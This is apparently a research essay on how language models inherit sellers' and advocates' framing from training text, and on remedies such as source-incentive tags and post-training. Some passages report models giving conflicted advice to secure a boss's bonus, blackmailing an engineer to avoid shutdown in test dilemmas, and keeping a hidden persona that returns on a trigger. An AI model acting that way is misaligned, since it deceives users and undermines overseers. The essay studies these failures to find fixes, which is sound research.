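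When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an additional 8.1 percentage points of the budget, while models that reported to an outside auditor recommended cutting an additional 4.3 points. That difference could be chance, but a follow-up experiment gave clearer results. In it, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 12.2 points when their own boss would get the bonus and by 4.2 points when another executive would.

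Some models wrote in their recommendations that a cut would secure the bonus, and gave this as a business reason for making it. Asking the models to first identify any conflicts of interest reduced the effect by only about a quarter, which could be chance. Telling them that the bonus was a conflict and must not influence the recommendation reduced the effect by 81%. This fits the YouTube result, where telling models what to look for helped, and suggests that a general reminder about bias may do little.

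The interested party in this experiment was the model's boss, not the author of a text, so the results are better evidence of how models act as conflicted advisers than of how they read. Several of the models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, were old when the study ran in April 2026. Imas works at Google DeepMind, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of three models that showed no significant effect. The paper declares no competing interests, but the data from its main experiment are public.

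### Why careful reading doesn't imply careful learning

In all of these tests, the model has the interested party's text in its context when it makes a judgement or a choice. In pretraining, it only predicts the text, and when a user later asks about purifiers, the sales page is no longer there to judge. A model that rated all 300 YouTube sponsorships exactly as the Bayesian model recommends could still have fully absorbed their framing if they had been in its training text.

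*Believe It or Not* has some evidence that reading a false claim and being trained on it affect a model differently. Llama 3.3 70B used most false claims in related tasks, whether they came from the prompt or from training. But claims from training were harder to dislodge when the model was told to rely on common sense and first principles. Other researchers found the same when they argued with models. The trained models also usually failed to find the error in a passage that repeated their false claim, unless the claim was very implausible. Training on slanted text could therefore make a model worse at spotting the same slant when it reads, because it would judge a new sales page against what it had learned from earlier ones.

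One trained model could reject a claim as a reader and still rely on it when nobody had asked whether it was true. It had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (the true law uses the square), and it used this false law to solve physics problems. When the researchers asked it to criticise a passage that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

Models may learn to discount some sources during training, as when they learned to trust statements with a reliable label. But sellers' pages seldom have such clear evidence of reliability.

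### A test that would join the two

Researchers could measure both kinds of discounting with the same documents. They would invent a type of household product, so that no existing text could affect the results, and write pairs of pages that make the same claims in nearly the same words. One page in each pair would clearly come from the manufacturer, and the other from a consumer magazine that takes no money from manufacturers.

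To measure discounting in reading, they would put one page in the prompt and ask the model to rate the product. To measure it in training, they would train one copy of the model on the manufacturer's pages and another on the magazine's, mixed with ordinary web text. They would then ask both copies for a rating with no page in the prompt and no mention of sources. For both measurements:

discount = 1 − (change in rating from the manufacturer's pages) / (change in rating from the magazine's pages)

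Invented results might look like this:

| | Rating before | After the magazine's pages | After the manufacturer's pages | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 50% |
| Training | 4.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4% |

This model would discount a source with a motive fairly well when reading it, but hardly at all when trained on it. Another model might do the reverse, or discount the source equally in both cases. The training test would need many more pages than the reading test, since *Believe It or Not* typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to instill a false claim. The researchers should also record what each copy of the model mentions without being asked, such as running costs, because its rating could stay the same while its framing changed.

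If the trained copy discounts the manufacturer's claims only slightly, a follow-up question would help to explain why. The researchers could ask the copy who usually makes these claims and what they gain, then ask for the rating again. If the copy named the manufacturer and lowered its rating, it had kept the information about the source but hadn't used it in the first rating, and a prompt like the one in the YouTube experiment might be enough to correct the slant. If it couldn't name the manufacturer, a prompt would do little, and developers would have to change the training itself.

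## Experiments with source labels in training

The simplest such change is to tell the model where each document came from. A crawler records the web address of every page, but developers usually train on the text alone. Several teams have added the address to the training text, a method researchers call metadata conditioning. Most of them wanted to train better models on less text, so their results bear on advocacy only indirectly.

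### Putting the address before the page

Gao and colleagues published the best-known version in 2025. It has three parts:

1. For the first 90% of training, a line naming the website (Wikipedia's address, for example) comes before each document.
2. The training penalty covers only the document. The model can use the address to predict the text, but it never has to predict the address.
3. For the last 10% of training, the documents have no addresses, so the model learns to work without them.

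In the mixture formula, a model has to infer the source s from the wording before it can predict which frame comes next. An address at the start of the text supplies s directly.

The last 10% was essential. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3% on ten standard tests when the questions came without an address, compared with 55.7% for a model with ordinary training. With all three parts in place, the average was 56.7%. Ordinary training took 240 billion tokens to reach that score, while the labelled model took 160 billion, or 33% fewer. These figures are for models with 1.6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also found gains at three other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though they had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

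A user can also put a web address in front of a question. On a test of common sense, the labelled model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% after the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues also made up a suitable web address for each of the ten tests. These raised the labelled model's average by 0.5 points but the ordinary model's by only 0.1.

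A model trained with a random string in place of each address did just as well as one trained with the real addresses, so the saving can't depend on what the addresses mean. The label seems to help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Labels that gave only the ending of the address, such as "org", helped less, probably because those groups are too broad.

### When labels don't help

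*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared three kinds of label on models with 1.5 billion parameters. With full web addresses, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Neither scores for educational quality nor labels for topic and format, which used the same categories as Wettig and colleagues' audit of web text, sped up training. The addresses helped only when each test question came with five worked examples. They raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.8% with the examples, but only to 46.9% without them. The researchers could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' procedure, possibly because the two experiments used different data, models and tests.

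*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, revised part of this result. The earlier comparison had rounded its quality scores to whole numbers, which left only three levels. The unrounded scores reduced the tokens needed by as much as addresses did. Free-form descriptions of topic and format, written by a language model, reduced them by about 20%. Training speed may depend more on how finely a label divides the text than on what the label is about.

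Labels in training can also make a model worse at completing short unlabelled prompts. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on sentences from 32 artificial grammars, then had them complete unlabelled sentences. In some training runs, half of the sentences carried a label that identified the grammar. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels wrote a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, while a model trained with labels that fully identified the grammar never did. Given 25 symbols, they scored 82% and 83%, respectively.

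The likely reason is that a model trained with source labels gets less practice at working out the source from a few words. This is a worry for chatbots because people ask short questions. But even a question like "Which air purifier should I buy?" contains far more information than five symbols of an artificial grammar, so there is little reason to expect the same collapse in English.

### Labels that change an answer

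All of those experiments measured general ability. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) came closer to the problem of framing by testing questions whose answers depend on the source's country, such as which agency publishes the census. They trained models from scratch on English-language news, and for some of the models they put each article's web address, country and continent before its text. In testing, they gave all the models the name of a country with each question.

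One experiment used 1,700 questions, each with a different right answer in two countries, to measure how often a model shifted towards the right answer for both. Among models with 3 billion parameters, the one trained with labels did so on 24.1% of the questions, compared with 21.4% for the one trained without them. With 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. Training with labels helped, but most of the shifts came from naming the country in the prompt, which also worked on a model trained without labels.

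Mukherjee and colleagues also left one continent out of the training text. Labels didn't make up for the missing articles, so a label for independent sources probably wouldn't make up for missing independent reviews.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) later described the use of labels in training a released model. A readable line before each training document gave its content type, language, domain and source. None of these fields records what the author stood to gain.

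### Learning which tag to trust

Earlier experiments tested whether a model can learn to trust one source more than another. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag representing the source and "xyz" is the alias.

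The first stage of training used statements about aliases, each marked with one of two tags, along with questions and answers about the same aliases. Statements with the first tag always matched the answers, and statements with the second never did. For instance, if a statement with the first tag said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". The second stage trained the model on new statements with both tags but no questions or answers, so nothing in the new text showed which statements were right.

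Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions about the new aliases whose statements had the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the model could only have learned the difference from how reliable each tag had been in the first stage. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also report one result that doesn't fit the others. They included new statements with a tag the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these statements than on those with the reliable tag. They can't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages into one. If the result held for real text, a model might give more weight to claims from an unknown company than to those from a magazine with a long record of accuracy.

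*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the main effect occurs because the model treats a source's reliability as a hypothesis that would explain the training data. Under this interpretation, the model treats a tag as a sign of reliability when the statements it labels help predict other text.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a related effect on how much a model remembers. They trained models on invented biographies. In one experiment, an eighth of the text described people whose details appeared 100 times each, and the rest was junk about 100 million other people who rarely reappeared. The junk cut the model's capacity for the useful facts to a twentieth of its level without junk. When they put a special token before each useful biography, without indicating what it meant, the capacity fell only by half. They suggested that website names would work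 the same way, with the model learning which sites are rich in knowledge.

The savings that Gao and colleagues later found with real addresses fit this suggestion but don't confirm it. The researchers say the model may give priority to useful sources, or may organise its training text better without favouring any of it, but they can't tell which explanation is right.

When sellers write most of the text on a topic, their claims recur often and agree with most of the other text. A tag that identified sellers could therefore lead a model to learn more from their text.

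### What a source-incentive tag would contain

A source-incentive tag would have three fields: who funds the author, which answer benefits the funder, and how directly. For documents about air purifiers, the tags might look like this:

| Document | Who funds the author | Which answer benefits them | How directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's buying guide | The manufacturer | Buy a purifier, preferably this brand | Sells the product |
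| Trade association's fact sheet | Several manufacturers | Most homes need a purifier | Members sell the product |
| Review blog with affiliate links | Shops | Buy any purifier through the blog | Commission on each sale |
| Consumer magazine without advertising | Subscribers | None known | None known |
| Unsigned article | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The middle field is the main difference from existing labels. Idahl and colleagues' commercial-bias labels grade how promotional a text is, but they don't record whom the promotion serves. A manufacturer has a strong stake in whether readers need a purifier but little stake in how static electricity traps dust, and a tag with this field would let a model treat the two subjects differently. The tag also separates "unknown" from "none known" so that documents of uncertain origin don't all count as independent.

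The tag leaves out the payment size because it had little effect on people's trust in research. Still, the *Beyond URLs* results are a reason to prefer a specific tag over just "commercial" or "independent".

A developer could put the tag before or after the document. In *Beyond URLs*, some labels came after the text, and the model had to predict them. Predicting incentive tags this way would give the model practice at working out who benefits from what it has just read, which might also help it judge web pages in its prompt. DEBUGLM used a similar arrangement to make a model name the dataset behind an answer.

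### Three possible uses

A tag could do three separate things:

- let a user ask for the independent view;
- make the model learn less from interested text;
- make the model's ordinary answers less slanted when nobody mentions a tag.

The evidence is strongest for letting users steer a model with labels. Adding web addresses to prompts changed Gao and colleagues' results, and adding country names changed Mukherjee and colleagues'. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, topic and format labels also steered what models wrote, though they didn't speed up training. Fan and colleagues strengthened the steering by calculating the model's next-token scores with and without the label and multiplying the difference by 1.5. A developer could do the same with a "none known" tag.

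But a user can already type "answer as an independent reviewer would", and the *MAPLE* results suggest that plain words might achieve most of what a tag would. Both also require the user to suspect a slant first.

Much less evidence supports the idea that a model would learn less from text tagged as coming from a seller. The model in the two-stage experiment discounted a source only after other text had repeatedly contradicted it. A tag alone provides no such contradiction, and people's tendency to discount sources too little gives no reason to expect the effect either.

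Changing how a model answers untagged prompts would do the most good, because most users will never type a tag. The closest evidence comes from *Inoculation Prompting*, in which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 further on maths questions, with half of the answers in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of the Spanish half only. The new model never answered in Spanish when tested without that instruction. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish answers, training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

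The mixture formula predicts something similar for tags. In the invented purifier example, sellers wrote 80 of 100 documents and used the favourable frame in 95% of them, while independent writers used it in 40%. Suppose that a developer tags sellers' documents and leaves the independent ones untagged. If the model treats an untagged question like an untagged document, its use of the frame depends on how many sellers' documents the developer catches:

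| Sellers' documents with a tag | Favourable frame in untagged answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 75% | 68% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 100% | 40% |

Tagging half of the sellers' documents makes little difference, since sellers would still have written two thirds of the untagged text. The developer would have to tag about 95% of the sellers' documents to bring the frame below 50%.

Gao and colleagues' procedure would spoil this effect. It removes every label for the last 10% of training, so the model would finish by learning that unlabeled text mostly comes from sellers. A developer who wanted to change the model's default answer would have to keep the labels on sellers' text until training ends.

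Random strings were enough to speed up training, but Tan and colleagues found that a label kept a trait out of ordinary answers only if it described the trait. They also taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then used the names as labels. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction, but "You are Alice" worked less well. GPT-4.1 had already learned what "Spanish" means before the experiment began. A model at the start of pretraining has learned nothing yet, so it might absorb a lot of sales copy before it learned what the tags meant.

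A label can also hide a trait without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1 models trained on data that gave them the persona of Adolf Hitler. With one label, the persona disappeared from ordinary answers and came back only under prompts very close to the label. In another evaluation, the rate of unwanted answers reached nearly 100% under a triggering prompt, compared with 31% in models trained without a label.

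*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness with a newly invented marker for unsafe text. Adding the marker to a prompt raised a measure of bad behaviour from 0.21 to 0.51, and prompts that negated the marker often had the same effect. If a purifier shop instructed its chatbot to help customers buy, the chatbot might therefore return to the sellers' framing that a tag had kept out of its ordinary answers. A user who wrote "don't answer like a manufacturer" might also bring that framing back by accident.

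### Hidden funding and copied text

Tags can only record what the developer knows. Authors rarely disclose payment, as Sah's count of fashion and beauty blogs showed. A ghostwritten paper would probably get the tag for independent research.

Wrongly tagging a source as reliable could be worse than having no tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the tags were right only 95% of the time. The model relied more on the tag than on whether a statement fitted the other evidence, and it absorbed wrong statements with the reliable tag more than right statements with the unreliable one. A company that got its work into a trusted category would therefore gain credibility from the honest documents there. If the truth came out years later, the developer could correct the tag, but the correction wouldn't change models already trained on it.

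Copying causes a more common version of this problem. Most of the text that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media was not on known official sites, so a developer who labeled text by web address would have missed it.

Copies of a text would need the same tag as the original. A developer could find them by looking for shared runs of words, as Waight and colleagues did. This would work for reprinted press releases and agreed slogans, but it would miss text that paraphrases the fact sheet.

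### The cost of labelling

Gao and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model to label each document with a topic of two or three words. This took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model, and they call it impractical. Incentives are harder to label than topics, because the funder, unlike the topic, often isn't in the text.

Labelling whole websites would take less work. In their corpus, the largest 2% of sites supplied 65% of the documents, so a developer could cover most of the corpus by investigating who owns those sites. But a lot of company text is on the millions of small sites this would leave out. For those, a developer could train a small classifier on a larger model's judgments, the method used for the page-type and commercial-bias labels. The classifier would probably recognise a shop easily and a paid review much less often.

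Developers could also take cost into account when choosing which topics to tag. They don't need to know who funds a page of chess puzzles, for example. If they tagged only documents about medicines, investments and a few hundred kinds of product, they would have far fewer to investigate, and could use the money saved to pay people to check the difficult cases.

### Who counts as interested, and how writers might respond

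Even with full information, people would disagree about how to tag some sources, such as a magazine that earns commission or a scientist who testifies against manufacturers in court.

Ratings of news outlets already cause disputes of this kind. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which studied how models that read images judge news sources, measured credibility with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. It acknowledges that these ratings are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. *The SMeL Test* likewise treats a source's trustworthiness as subjective and dependent on context.

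Source-incentive tags would avoid some of these arguments because they record a relationship that AI developers can check, such as "receives commission from shops", rather than an opinion, such as "biased". Developers would still have to use judgement in choosing which relationships to record and in naming the answer that benefits the funder. They would also have a conflict of interest when tagging text about AI, its regulation or their competitors. Publishing the tags would at least let outsiders find omissions.

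A manufacturer could avoid a tag by moving its buying guide to a separate website with a neutral name, or by paying a blogger in a way that leaves no trace. Brand-as-Memory's ethics statement warns that people could exploit a model's reliance on particular sources to launder content. A company could even run an accurate review site for years to build a good record, then use it to promote one product. Krasheninnikov and colleagues worry that, without anyone planning it, a model could come to treat conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings as reliable because so much text appears to support them.

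A seller could write a fake tag at the top of a page, claiming to have no stake, but a developer could easily block this trick. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, EPFL researchers enclosed their labels between two new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. A developer who did the same could make sure that the tokenizer never produced those tokens from ordinary web text.

### An experiment that would test the tags

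No one appears to have published a test of tags that record funding or incentives. A university could probably afford to run such a test, since Mukherjee and colleagues trained each of their 1-billion-parameter models in about five days on four GPUs.

As in the proposed comparison of reading and training, researchers would invent the products, this time several dozen kinds. For each product, sellers would write 80% of the documents and independent reviewers 20%, with different habits of framing but no false statements. Some accurate facts, such as a machine's weight, would appear only in the sellers' documents. The researchers would mix all of this into ordinary web text and train models from scratch on the same documents with different labels:

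| Training group | Label on sellers' documents | Label on independent documents |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | None | None |
| Addresses | Web address | Web address |
| Codes | A random code | A different random code |
| Full tags | Source-incentive tag | Tag with "none known" |
| One-sided tags | Source-incentive tag | None |
| Leaky tags | Source-incentive tag on three quarters | None |
| Shuffled tags | Tags at random | Tags at random |

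In the groups with codes or tags, real product pages in the web text would need them too, so that the model could learn how they work before training on text about an invented product. Labels would stay on until the end of training. Comparing full tags with codes would show whether the meaning of a tag matters, and comparing full tags with shuffled ones would control for any benefit from the extra words alone. The group with leaky tags would show how much damage hidden funding does. With three runs per group, the experiment would take about 105 days on one machine with four GPUs.

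Each model would then answer the same questions in four ways: with no tag, with the "none known" tag, with a seller's tag, and with a request in plain words for an independent view. Researchers would score the answers for closeness to sellers, from 0 to 1, as in the purifier audit. A model that reproduced the mixture would score 0.80 without a tag. The three possible uses would leave different patterns, shown here with invented scores for each effect on its own:

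| Effect of the tags | No tag in the prompt | "None known" tag | Seller's tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Users can choose a view | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Model learned less from sellers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary answers changed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The seller's tag is the most informative prompt. It wouldn't bring back the sellers' view if the model had learned little from them, but the view would return in full if the tags had only changed the model's ordinary answer. Facts that only sellers supplied, such as what the machines weigh, would provide another check, because a model that had stopped learning from sellers wouldn't know them. When the prompt requests an independent view in plain words, the important score is that of the model trained without tags. If that model gave an independent view whenever asked, tags would add nothing for users who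 ask.

The researchers should also vary the length of the questions, because of the failures with short prompts in artificial grammars. Some prompts should resemble a seller's tag, such as instructions for a shop assistant. The researchers should then give every model the same post-training and repeat the measurements. Gao and colleagues didn't study post-training, which removed most of the preference for Boeing or Pfizer in Graf and colleagues' larger models. If it also removed the slant from the models trained without labels, there would be very little left for the tags to correct.

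## Evidence on other remedies: data selection, post-training and answers that name their sources

Labels leave the training text unchanged. A developer could instead choose different text, use post-training to teach the model to weigh sources, or show users in the model's answers who gains from a claim. Researchers have measured the effects of post-training in the most detail, but they were studying a different problem, models that blackmail people in fictional dilemmas.

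### Removing copies and changing the mix

Developers already remove near-copies from training text. A common method compares the five-word sequences in each pair of documents, much as Waight and colleagues did. The pair's score is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. If the score is above about 0.75, the developer keeps only one of the documents.

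Slight rewording can keep this check from detecting a copy. Suppose a shop copies a passage of 100 runs from a manufacturer's fact sheet and changes three words, spaced well apart. Each change breaks the five runs that contain that word, so 85 survive. The two passages together contain 115 different runs and share 85 of them, for a score of 0.74. With 14 such changes, the score is 0.18, below even the 0.2 that Waight and colleagues counted as a match. A full paraphrase could keep every claim and omission without sharing any runs.

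A developer who removed documents with similar meaning, instead of similar wording, might delete an independent review of a machine because it is close in meaning to the manufacturer's guide. The text-search methods in *DataDignity* had similar trouble telling documents that supported an answer from documents that only covered the same subject.

Another option is to keep all the documents but give related ones less weight. The formula for the effective number of opinions implies a weight of 1/(1 + (n − 1)r) for each of n documents whose errors have correlation r. With 80 sellers' documents and r = 0.9, each would count for about a seventieth of an independent opinion. But nobody knows r for real web pages, so a developer would have to guess it from who owns the sites, who funds them and which claims they share.

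Adding independent text avoids that guess but takes a lot of text. For the purifier example, with its 80 sellers' documents and 20 independent ones, the table compares adding independent documents with removing sellers' documents:

| Favourable frame in the model's answers | Independent documents needed if all 80 sellers' documents stay | Sellers' documents left if the 20 independent ones stay |
|---|---|---|
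| 84% (no change) | 20 | 80 |
| 70% | 67 | 24 |
| 60% | 140 | 11 |
| 50% | 360 | 4 |

To get from 84% to 50%, a developer would need 340 more independent articles about purifiers, which probably don't exist. It could instead train on the existing 20 articles 18 times each. Graf and colleagues' brand experiment, which repeated 40 short texts many times, suggests that this can work, at least before post-training. But one reviewer's mistake would also appear 18 times, and the model would again be treating copies as separate opinions. A language model could write new articles, though it would probably draw on the same sellers' text.

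### Filters and lost knowledge

Wettig and colleagues' figures suggest that quality filters don't favour corporate prose overall, even though marketing departments can pay for good editing. FineWeb-Edu did, however, cut user reviews even more than product pages. A filter could still give higher scores to the most polished advocacy within each type of page. To test this, researchers could write pairs of pages that make the same claims, one in a copywriter's style and one in an amateur's, and compare the filter's scores.

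Removing sellers' text also removes the useful information in it. If a developer cut the 80 documents to four, the model might lose most of the available airflow measurements and filter sizes. The loss could be more serious in medicine, where a drug's maker often pays for the main trials.

A developer could try to remove the framing but keep the facts, for example by turning each product page into a table of specifications. The model would then learn a machine's airflow without the claim that most homes need such a machine. The table would still leave out the price of filters if the manufacturer never published it.

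### When a correction creates false balance

Correcting for interested sources can damage a sound consensus, particularly if the developer recognises the interests on only one side. Consider an invented set of 1,100 documents about whether a vaccine is safe:

| Who wrote the documents | Number | Number that call the vaccine safe |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Independent scientists | 40 | 38 |
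| Sellers of alternative remedies | 60 | 0 |

Of all these documents, 94% call the vaccine safe. If the developer removes the manufacturers' documents but keeps the remedy sellers' because it mistakes them for independent critics, the figure falls to 38%. If it removes both groups, the figure is 95%, which matches the scientists' view. Sellers of alternative remedies are often small businesses or individual bloggers, so a developer could easily miss their financial interest.

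A developer could also create false balance by giving each side equal space, which would turn the scientists' 95% into 50%, or correct a slant that isn't there. In the small audit of nicotine advice, most of the slant was already against the industry's newer products, so giving the industry's text less weight might have made those answers worse. It is safer to compare a model's answers with an independent baseline first, and change the training text only if the answers lean towards the interested party.

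### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers can also write down how a model should treat disagreement and then train it to behave that way. OpenAI publishes such a document, the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including honesty and transparency. Approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because they seem likely to welcome it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

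This default should make a model less likely to flatter someone who has just bought a purifier. It does less about inherited advocacy, because a model trained mainly on sellers' text may treat their account as objective.

The previous version of OpenAI's Model Spec covers objectivity in detail. It is probably still a fair guide to the current one, since the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two and found them "philosophically and practically similar" overall (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the earlier version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those supported by reliable sources, and to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI also told them to answer plainly, without false neutrality, where no valid opposing view exists, which partly guards against false balance.

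When interested parties write most of the text, how widely a view seems to be accepted can differ from how well the evidence supports it. A model has no survey of informed people's views on purifiers, so it may judge a view's acceptance by how often it appears. In the purifier example, the favourable frame would seem to have 84% acceptance, so a model that followed the rule faithfully could give the sellers' frame most of the attention.

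OpenAI's guidance on objectivity doesn't mention a source's financial interest. In one of its examples, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved answer gives advantages and drawbacks of each, and mentions that breeders typically socialise puppies early. Only the disapproved answer warns that some commercial breeders may put profit before the animals' welfare. OpenAI rejects that answer for its moralising tone, not for the warning, but a model trained on this pair could still learn to leave the profit motive out of balanced answers.

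Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand the relevant considerations well enough to work out any rules itself. It asks Claude to give balanced information where informed people disagree and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. It also asks Claude to be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites, but this may not cover a manufacturer's buying guide, which can be well written and accurate. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data.

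### How far the training carries

A written principle is useful only if a model applies it to questions that its post-training didn't cover. The best evidence on this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied fictional dilemmas where a model could reach a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 examples of a model refusing that option in very similar situations, but the rate fell only to 15%. Adding the model's ethical reasoning to the examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on situations so close to the test did not improve the model's results in separate audits of its behaviour.

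Training on a different kind of example, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, worked better. It matched the best result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model also did better in a broader audit.

If this carries over to advocacy, developers should teach a model why a seller's silence about running costs matters, as well as showing it answers that mention those costs. A model trained on thousands of good answers about purifiers might learn to mention filter costs but still repeat a mattress company's framing.

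One step of the method would be hard to apply to advocacy framing. Before training, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the model chose unethically 19% of the time instead of 1%. Claude could improve the advice because blackmail is easy to recognise as wrong. To improve an answer about purifiers, it would have to notice what the answer leaves out, and it may have learned about purifiers from the same sellers whose framing the answer repeats.

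Other work on generalisation is more encouraging. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which Spec the documents discussed. Explaining to a model why incentives matter might therefore affect what it learns from later examples. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to counter ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods still worked on a test the agents hadn't optimised for, in conversational audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

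The agents could measure their progress on those ten failures with existing public tests, but inherited advocacy has no comparable test. The closeness score from the purifier audit could serve as one, although a model might learn to mention the items on the checklist and nothing else.

Lindsey (2026), who studies models' internal workings at Anthropic, is less optimistic. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic gains if people believe its training works, so this admission deserves some extra weight. It is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who found narrow effects from narrow examples. None of these studies tested whether a model stops repeating an interested party's framing.

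### A topic known only from the industry

The hardest case is a topic the model knows almost entirely from the industry's account. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. If they are right, a model asked about a product that only sellers have written about would fall back on the sellers' account.

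Teaching a model to weigh sources in general could still help somewhat. Printer makers advertise the printer more than the ink, and a model that has learned this pattern could raise the question of what an unfamiliar appliance costs to run. It could also warn the user that most of its information about the appliance probably comes from manufacturers.

The model still couldn't supply the missing price, and it would be unlikely to infer a drawback that no familiar product shares. It would also first have to detect that its knowledge is one-sided, which is hard because ordinary training keeps no record of who wrote what. If it can't, it may treat every claim as equally doubtful, as some models did when Pradhan and Goley gave them a checklist for spotting bad statistics.

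Researchers could test this with invented products described only by sellers. They would train one copy of a model on examples of evaluating sources about other products that include reasons, and another copy on the same examples without the reasons. Ideally, a model would ask about running costs and state its uncertainty, but still give the product's weight correctly. If it also doubted the weight, it would have learned to distrust sellers in general, which is less useful.

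### Answers that say who gains

A chatbot could also leave the judgement to its user. For example, it might write that manufacturers recommend choosing a purifier by airflow, and that a consumer magazine that takes no money from them also advises checking the price of filters.

Identifying who is behind a claim is much easier when the system retrieves it from a web page than when the model learned it in training. A retrieved page has an address, so the system can look up the site's owner before writing the answer. For a learned claim, the model has to infer who usually makes it. A wrong guess could be damaging, for instance if the chatbot told users that a company was paying a named scientist.

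OpenAI's 2025 Spec arguably calls for such notices in some cases, because it counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie by omission. Most users would probably want to know if a recommendation rests on a single retrieved page from the manufacturer. The rule doesn't cover a slant that the model hasn't detected, because that omission isn't deliberate.

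These notices might not improve users' decisions, since disclosure often failed in the experiments on people. The notices could also become so common that users ignore them, since company-owned sites supplied so many of the citations that *Navigating the Shift* counted in answers to users who were ready to buy.

Loewenstein and colleagues found that people discount conflicted advice better when it appears beside labelled independent advice. This suggests that an answer that sets the manufacturer's advice next to the magazine's, and identifies both, should work better than a warning at the bottom. If no independent source exists, the answer should include that fact.

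An experiment on this would need both slanted and accurate answers. Some participants would see each answer with no notice, some with the source's name, some with the source's name and what the source gains, and some with an independent view as well. If a notice lowered trust in all the answers equally, it would not help people tell good advice from bad. A useful notice would lower trust mainly in the slanted answers, or prompt people to ask about costs those answers left out.

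### Who decides which sources are interested

All of these remedies give power to whoever draws up the list of interested parties. That person or company can reduce a source's weight in training or attach a warning to it, and most users will never see the list.

Rating the reliability of web text involves many choices, as *TRACE* (Chandra, El Filali and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Its system gives text a reliability score from 0.1 to 1 and explains the score. To create the training data, the researchers combined three rating services' assessments of each source, weighting Media Bias/Fact Check at 40%, Ad Fontes Media at 35% and NewsGuard at 25%, based on their own view of each service's coverage and rigour. Nearly all the resulting scores were high, so they made less reliable examples by damaging articles, for instance by changing numbers, swapping words for their opposites or inserting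 nonsense. None of these changes resembles advocacy framing, so a polished buying guide that leaves out the price of filters might well get a high score.

The explanations are also a concern. One model produces the score and another writes the reasons for it. When Chandra and colleagues changed the score, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, the reasons changed to match in 89% of cases. They count this as a success because the explanation is meant to follow the score, but it also means that anyone who controls the scores gets a plausible justification for each one.

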